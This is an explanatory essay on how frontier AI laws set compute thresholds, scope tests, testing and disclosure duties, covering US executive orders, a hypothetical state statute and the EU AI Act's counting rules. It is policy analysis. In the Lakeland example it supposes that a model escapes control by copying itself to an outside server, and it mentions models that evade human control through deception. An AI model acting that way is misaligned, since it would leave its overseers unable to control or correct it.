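# Drafting AI laws with several linked parameters: compute thresholds, testing duties and disclosure terms

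## What a frontier AI law has to set

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The European Union adopted such a law in 2024, California and New York followed in 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026. These laws generally require a company to work out what severe harm its model could cause, publish a plan for preventing that harm, and tell a public authority when something goes wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognise a distinct category of the most advanced systems, but they use different names for it. A 2023 US executive order used "dual-use foundation models", the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models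 with systemic risk", and many researchers and developers prefer "frontier models". Deciding where the category begins is harder than naming it.

Somebody has to settle that in words and numbers that a court can apply, and the starting line is only one of about eight such choices. Each is a parameter: a number, definition or deadline that a drafter sets. (Engineers use the same word for the values that a model learns in training. Those are the model's weights, and no drafter touches them.)

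### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most of these laws identify frontier models by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one multiplication. The usual threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26, ten times as much, in the United States.

A compute threshold counts total operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car travels and chip speed to how fast it goes. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, performs 10^19 a second in total and reaches 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Policy writers often confuse the two measures. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International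 Studies' detailed comparison of nine frameworks, defines FLOPs as operations "per second". A statute that made this mistake with a 10^26 threshold would require a speed that no existing machine can reach.

Lawmakers would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but no agreed test for that exists, so they use compute as a substitute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the basic case for compute: it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to define and measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

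The correlation between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and size. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on simple sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that a company trying to evade regulation can tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it weaker in general, but a company that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

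Developers plan large training runs months ahead and budget the chips, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts. A law with a compute threshold can therefore impose duties during training, such as guarding the weights against theft. Capability tests can be run only once there is a model to test, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

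Compute is easier for a developer to measure than for outsiders to check. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so outsiders could in principle verify a total, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Outsiders therefore have to estimate. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Where developers had published too little, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that missed the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. By May 2026, a count that CSIS took from Epoch AI placed the same, unchanged model above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that most US laws use.

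Compute thresholds reach few companies mainly because large training runs are expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. The May 2026 count had only three models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen more above the European threshold of 10^25, so the lower threshold covered about six times as many models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one by the end of 2028. The paper also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which captured a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

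The main criticism of compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk imperfectly. Better methods get more out of each FLOP. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a small company, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an openly available model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run used around half of GPT-3's compute, hundreds of times less than 10^26 FLOP, and cost about half a million dollars.

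Models also increasingly gain ability outside the main training run. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and by spending more compute on each answer (inference compute). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) noted that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below the 10^26 threshold then under consideration in California. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that GPT-5, released a year after o1, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference. Some dangerous models are also small. When researchers set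 MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. Heim treats the threshold only as a trigger for further scrutiny, which seems right but answers only half of the objection. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, later testing can show that it is harmless, and the company has lost some time and money. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, nobody has to examine it, so there is no later step to catch the error.

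### Eight parameters in one invented law

CSIS found that the nine frameworks it studied tend to agree on how to govern a model but differ on which models, risks and harms to govern. Much of that difference is in a few parameters that nearly every frontier AI law has to set. The table shows how they might appear in the statute of an imaginary state, Lakeland.

| Parameter | What the drafter decides | Lakeland's choice |
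|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Who owes the duties | Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and took in more than $500 million last year |
| Definition of harm | Which outcomes the law aims to prevent | More than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident in which a model helped to make a weapon or carried out a cyberattack |
| Testing duty | What the company must assess, and when | Assess each such model for that harm before release, following the company's own safety framework; an outside auditor checks yearly that it did so |
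| Disclosure terms | What the public gets to read | The safety framework, and a transparency report at each release |
| Reporting deadlines | How fast the authority must hear of trouble | 15 days for an event that raises the risk of the defined harm; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalties | What a breach costs | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Start date | When the duties begin | 1 January 2028 |
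| Update clause | Who may change the numbers, and in which direction | A state agency may raise the compute figure once a year and may not lower it |

Suppose a company named Alder has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue of $2 billion. It meets both parts of Lakeland's scope test, so it must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law's definition of harm, not the scope test, determines what the framework must cover. That definition includes weapons and cyberattacks, so Alder must test for those.

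Suppose Alder's engineers begin to worry that the model might escape their control. Lakeland's definition leaves out loss of control, so Alder's framework need not mention it. The auditor compares Alder's conduct with that framework and so has nothing to check on the subject. If the model later copies itself to an outside server, with no weapon or cyberattack involved, the 15-day reporting deadline does not apply, because the reporting clause uses the same definition. Alder cannot be fined either, because it has not breached any duty. Adding "or escaped human control" to the definition would change the contents of four other rows in the table.

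The update clause affects every duty tied to the compute threshold. If the agency raises the threshold to 10^27, Alder falls outside the law, and its framework, audits and incident reports stop being compulsory even though the public is still using the same model. Lakeland's agency could not reverse the mistake, since the clause only lets it raise the threshold. Companies need the start date to plan, and the deadline is fairer if they can work out in advance whether the law covers them.

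### Building the scope test

Lakeland joined its two conditions with "and". A start-up that trains a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model on investors' money and earns $40 million a year would therefore have no duties under the law, and neither would a search company that earns $30 billion and has never trained a model above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the drafter had written "or", the law would cover both. Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of covered companies, while adding one with "or" can only enlarge it.

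Whether a law joins its thresholds with "and" or "or" also affects how companies can avoid coverage. Under "and", a company can stay below any one threshold, for instance by training in a subsidiary with little revenue, unless the law counts affiliates together. Under "or", it has to stay below all of them, but each condition must then make sense by itself. A test of $500 million in revenue alone would cover supermarkets. In 2024, critics of California's SB 1047 expected a compute threshold alone to cover ever smaller developers as chips got cheaper. An amendment added a $100 million cost condition with "and", though the governor later vetoed the bill.

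A drafter also has to decide whether crossing the compute threshold is enough to put a model in the regulated category. Under a fixed rule it is, while under a presumption the model is covered unless someone shows that it doesn't belong. The EU uses a presumption for its 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Heim drew attention to the word "presumed" because it means that compute is not the sole test. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold. When compute is a poor proxy, this approach lets regulators exempt models the threshold wrongly covers and add ones it misses, but it needs an authority with enough staff to consider the arguments. A state without one has a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold.

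A law also has to set whether its threshold applies to models, based on the compute used in training, or to companies, based on facts about the firm such as its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for a company threshold in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also mention "disjunctive" and "conjunctive" variants, which join conditions with "or" and "and" respectively. They argue that firms at the frontier change more slowly than models do, so the threshold would need less frequent revision, and that several risks don't belong to any single model. For example, a firm might hire a saboteur, run hundreds of small models together as one system, or let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm.

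Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is strong on duties but weaker on triggers. A law can use a model threshold to identify the firm and then regulate the firm's conduct as a whole, a hybrid they also raise. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold misses low-budget breakthroughs. A laboratory like Magic, with a training budget of half a million to a few million dollars, could fall far below both.

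### The California report on thresholds

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, to lead an expert study. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the developer (such as its headcount), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test) or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

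The group's default advice is to match the quantity that determines a law's coverage to the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can exempt small businesses, while a law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should be based on tests for that ability. The group also singled out three practical considerations that can favor a different choice: when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. User numbers, for example, exist only after release, which is too late for any duty about training data. Verification matters because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it does not. The group pointed to an earlier New York AI rule, under which such "null compliance" was widespread.

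The group was less favorable than Ball and Ramakrishnan to thresholds based on company size. It judged generic developer thresholds undesirable because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a highly influential model, OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some conventional measures, and a large company from another industry might fall in scope just for experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending rather than headcount would exclude that last company, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The group concluded that compute should not be the only criterion and may work best as an easy first filter. Tests of dangerous abilities and measures of real-world impact come closer to what lawmakers care about, but neither yet had the agreed methods or the data to support a law.

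Most update clauses let someone change the number at which a threshold is set. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers also be able to replace the metric, so that a law based on FLOP could switch to another measure if FLOP became much less meaningful. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which reserves its fullest duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Revenue is a conventional company measure of the sort the group had warned about.

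## Two US executive orders, 2023 and 2026

The figure of 10^26 FLOP entered American policy through *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, then signed an order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. But Biden's order uses numbers to define its scope, while Trump's has none and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decide what is covered.

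### The three numbers of 2023

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to build them. The order defines these models largely by ability. They are trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of weights, work in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

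A model also counts if it could easily be modified to do these things, even if it has safeguards against misuse. Paul Scharre explained why in annotations published by the think tank CNAS (2023): training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of extra training can remove its safeguards.

A company cannot apply such a definition to a model it has not yet trained, so the order set numerical thresholds. These would apply until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, which the Secretary would then update regularly.

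| What the order covered | Threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training activities and plans, and the security around them; who holds the weights, and how they protect them; red-team results and related safety measures |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
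| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | Its existence, its location and its total computing power |

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests, but the reporting clause did not require them to run any. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had 270 days to write guidance on testing, three times as long as Commerce had to start the reporting. Until that guidance was written, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already done on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had tested for none of these had no results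 to send, so a disclosure term without a testing duty requires the most disclosure from the companies that test most.

The cluster threshold is a speed and the model thresholds are total operations, so together they give a minimum training time. A cluster running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, a little under 12 days, and 10^23 in about 17 minutes. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so a month is a more realistic figure for 10^26. Such a cluster needs 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. From the cluster reports, the government would have learned who could train a model above the general threshold within weeks, and where. The model reports would have covered what companies were actually training.

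These two duties applied separately, so a company that trained a large model on a slower cluster still had to report the model. Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule on foreign customers of American cloud providers. Under its default test, providers would report a foreign customer's training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A customer who rented half that capacity would fall outside the default, and the run would still take only 23 days at full speed instead of 12.

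### Where the figures came from

The order gives no reason for any of the three figures, so an explanation has to start from how they compared with the models of October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The general threshold of 10^26 was about five times higher, above every publicly known model. The drafters seem to have chosen a power of ten that would exempt existing models and cover the next generation. This is an inference from the timing, and nothing in the text ties 10^26 to a particular dangerous ability.

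The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, most probably because biological models are so much smaller. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences learns from a narrow kind of data and can become useful for designing molecules with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a chatbot. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of these models, even though the order's drafters were plainly worried about biological weapons. The lower threshold was also stricter in practice, since at least one existing model had already passed it when none was known to have passed the general one. Epoch AI estimated that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from 2023, was trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

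The biological clause had two weaknesses. First, the reporting duty relied on the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which protein models fit poorly because few are trained on broad data or work in many contexts. The default thresholds avoided this problem by applying to "any model" above them. The second weakness, the word "primarily", is harder to fix. A developer who trained a model on 40 per cent biological sequences and 60 per cent scientific text could argue that the 10^26 threshold applied, even if the model used as much biological data as one covered by the 10^23 threshold.

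### A threshold that the government has classified

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that its new Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. Trump's order followed on 2 June. It gave a group of departments and agencies 60 days to produce, among other things, a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

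The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

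The 2026 order covers a narrower set of harms than the one it replaced because its threshold depends only on cyber ability. Under its wording, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, no matter how much compute went into it.

Little else is public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that officials had met their deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order did not classify the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it. After a meeting with the leading companies, the covered models, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners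 were still unknown to the public and to much of the industry, according to Fortune (2026).

Some of what is known about the scope comes from people who spoke to reporters. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told companies on 4 August that the testing would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. Neither article gives a score, a test or a number.

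The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September, and said in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the government had disclosed neither the framework's contents nor its legal basis. The government answered on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government's index of those records lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which may contain all the rules for the most powerful American models.

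### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government restricted two models before the framework existed. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which under export-control law imposes a licence requirement on a named company without any general rule. Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

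The letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everybody because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic had already released Fable widely. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

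Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported its stated reason, which was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by Dawn, 2026). That reason would apply to any very capable model, and no compute figure, benchmark score or revenue test triggered the action. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

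Commerce first authorised access for specific trusted partners and then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after the letter. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. The wider release was approved in early July.

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both described the order as a licensing regime in practice. The Center also called the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause against mandatory licensing. On a strict reading there is no contradiction, because the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Commerce used export powers that exist independently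 of it. A company that relied on the word "voluntary" would still have been misled, because the clause did not restrict export controls, the government's strongest tool.

Biden's order would not have stopped the release either. If the models had passed 10^26 operations, the government would have received Anthropic's test results on software vulnerabilities, but the reporting clause gave it no power to delay the release. The two episodes therefore differ partly in the power that officials used. A public threshold attached to the same export powers would have been a much heavier rule than Biden's.

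### Public numbers against official discretion

The 2023 design is much easier for a company planning a training run, because the company knows in advance whether it will have to report. Under the 2026 order it has to ask, and the answer depends on testing for abilities that the model may not develop until late in training. Large laboratories that already talk to the White House can manage this, but a smaller one may not know whether it is near the threshold.

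Companies can also plan around a public threshold. A developer can end a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, or put the money into reinforcement learning and a smaller base model. The best argument for classifying the benchmark is that nobody can aim just below a secret threshold, and a secret test is harder to game. But the reporting on open-weight models suggests that a company could avoid the scheme without inside knowledge by publishing its weights. A company can also decline to take part, because the scheme is voluntary, if it is willing to risk a letter like Anthropic's.

 

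Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends the design on grounds of speed. The Straits Times reported him saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it had gone through its process. Compute thresholds do become outdated, as efficiency gains since 2023 show, but Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce change all three numbers without going back to the president, so a threshold can be both flexible and public. Semafor defends the design differently, arguing that the government is still learning what to test for and has reason to keep knowledge of offensive cyber abilities to itself. That justifies keeping the content of the tests secret, but does not obviously justify concealing who must be tested.

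Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Anthropic received a binding letter and OpenAI received a request within two weeks of each other. The difference may reflect what the models could do, the fact that Fable was already publicly available, or the government's long-running dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "almost vibes-based system".

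Legislators can also reuse a public threshold after the order that set it has ended, whereas no state can copy a classified one. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, but California's legislators used its 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and again in SB 53. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act in Congress could draw on it too.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes combining the two designs. She notes that for decades the government has published thresholds for export controls, such as the bit length of encryption or the speed of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face review, and keeping the tests secret. This would restore most of the predictability of the 2023 order and keep the benchmark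 hard to game. It would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold, unless officials could also designate such a model individually, as the EU can, and had to give reasons.

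## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, already combines a public compute threshold with a power to designate individual models that fall below it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, graded by risk. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments added the chapter on general-purpose models before the EU published the law in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service.

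The chapter has two tiers of duties. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market owes a basic set, mostly about documentation and copyright. A company whose model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" also has duties about severe harm. Neither tier depends on company size, so a start-up and Google owe the same duties for the same model. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises both tiers.

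### The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Few companies could confidently apply that definition to their own model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

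The figure comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion weights and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission converted this into compute with a standard approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The factor is six because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training process calculates how to adjust the weights. A model with 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission worked through eight unnamed models of roughly this size, and seven came out at or above the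 10^23 threshold. The eighth had the most weights, 3.8 billion, but its developer had used only 3.3 trillion tokens, so it came to 7.5 × 10^22. A model with 600 million weights exceeded the threshold because its developer had used 36 trillion tokens.

The consultation draft set a lower figure. The Commission raised it because some of its first examples were models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, and it did not think the Act should cover such models.

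The 10^23 FLOP test is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose, and it can be wrong in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess model trained with the same compute does not pass. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it has the required breadth.

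### What a company has to count

The Commission uses a different counting rule for each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, a company counts only the operations that directly update the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, where the upper tier begins, it counts all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model). If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it builds on existing weights, it adds the compute that produced them.

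When counting a model's training compute, the company may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, training reward models (which score outputs during training) and generating publicly accessible synthetic data. If it trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, it may also leave out the compute that trained the larger model.

Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run, 1.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning (further training for particular skills) and 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the upper threshold. If the company publishes the synthetic data, the 2 × 10^24 no longer counts and the total falls to 8.5 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who downloads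 the data, but on a literal reading the exclusion also applies to the company that generated it.

The distillation exclusion probably matters more. A company can train a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and pass much of its ability to a small one whose counted compute is far below 10^25. The large model is in the upper tier if the company sells it in the EU, but the compute threshold does not cover the small one.

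The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Wider disagreements about how to measure compute arise under every law that uses it.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Unlike Biden's threshold, this one was low enough from the start to cover GPT-4.

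Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before training starts. If a company estimates on 1 March that a run beginning in April will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its notice is due by 15 March. The company must state the figure to two significant digits and describe its method.

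A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because the Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training, which starts the two-week notification period.

### Rebutting the presumption

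A company can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It must submit this argument with its notice and bears the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission asks for supporting benchmark results and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size, training methods and expected use of tools.

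The early notice makes an exemption harder to get. A company that notifies before training has no model to test, so it must rely on forecasts from smaller runs. The Commission accepts forecasts but also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, so a model that could help with a cyberattack stays in the upper tier even if its developer has trained it to refuse.

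Filing an argument does not suspend the duties. If the Commission intends to reject it, the company can see the draft decision and the file, and respond. If the Commission accepts it, the upper-tier duties end when the company receives the decision, but the company must notify again if the underlying facts change substantially.

Rebuttals should become easier over time because the level of ability the Commission counts as "most advanced" rises as models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023, but one with the same compute and an ordinary design has a good argument for exemption once the largest training runs pass 10^26.

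### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by decision, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Under Annex XIII, a model is also presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Several of these criteria cover things that training compute does not measure, and the European Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

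Designation by the Commission is the Act's main way to cover small but capable models. A distilled model at 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as frontier models is a natural candidate. But the Commission must first notice the model and build a case, and the duties begin only when the company learns of the decision. A company that should have notified the Commission and didn't is in a worse position, since its duties date from when its model met the condition and the Commission may fine it for failing to notify. A company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons.

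The Commission must also keep an up-to-date public list of models in the upper tier, subject to trade secrets. Its web pages showed no Annex XIII designation by early December 2026. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). That designation depends on having 45 million monthly users in the EU and does not affect the model's tier under the AI Act.

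### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further. The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider, but does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The Commission considers that this normally happens, for the modified model, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a proportion because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a model with more weights, so a fixed number would have treated small and large models differently.

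Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate that the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 per cent of the original, therefore does not become a provider. A company that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP becomes one, and the Commission presumes that its modified model is in the upper tier because the original is. The company must notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties, but its technical documentation and summary of training content need only cover its own changes.

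If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an upper-tier model. The bank's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then make it a provider. When the original developer does not disclose its compute, the amount a modifier can use without becoming a provider can therefore fall to roughly a quarter of what it would be for a model like Llama.

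The proportional rule also leaves a gap near the upper threshold. A base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside the upper tier. A modifier who adds 4 × 10^24 has added more than a third, so the modifier becomes the provider, and the combined total of 1.3 × 10^25 triggers the upper-tier duties. A modifier who adds only 2 × 10^24 still brings the total above the threshold, to 1.1 × 10^25, but does not become a provider, and the original developer never crossed 10^25. On the guidelines' figures, nobody has upper-tier duties for that model. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change was significant enough to make the modifier a provider.

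The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as forward-looking. The rule may come to matter because developers are spending more compute on training after the main run.

### The duties in each tier

The table lists the duties in Articles 52 to 55. The middle column covers models released under a free and open-source licence, which are exempt from some of the lower-tier duties.

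| Duty | General-purpose model | Same, with a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, whatever the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
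| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

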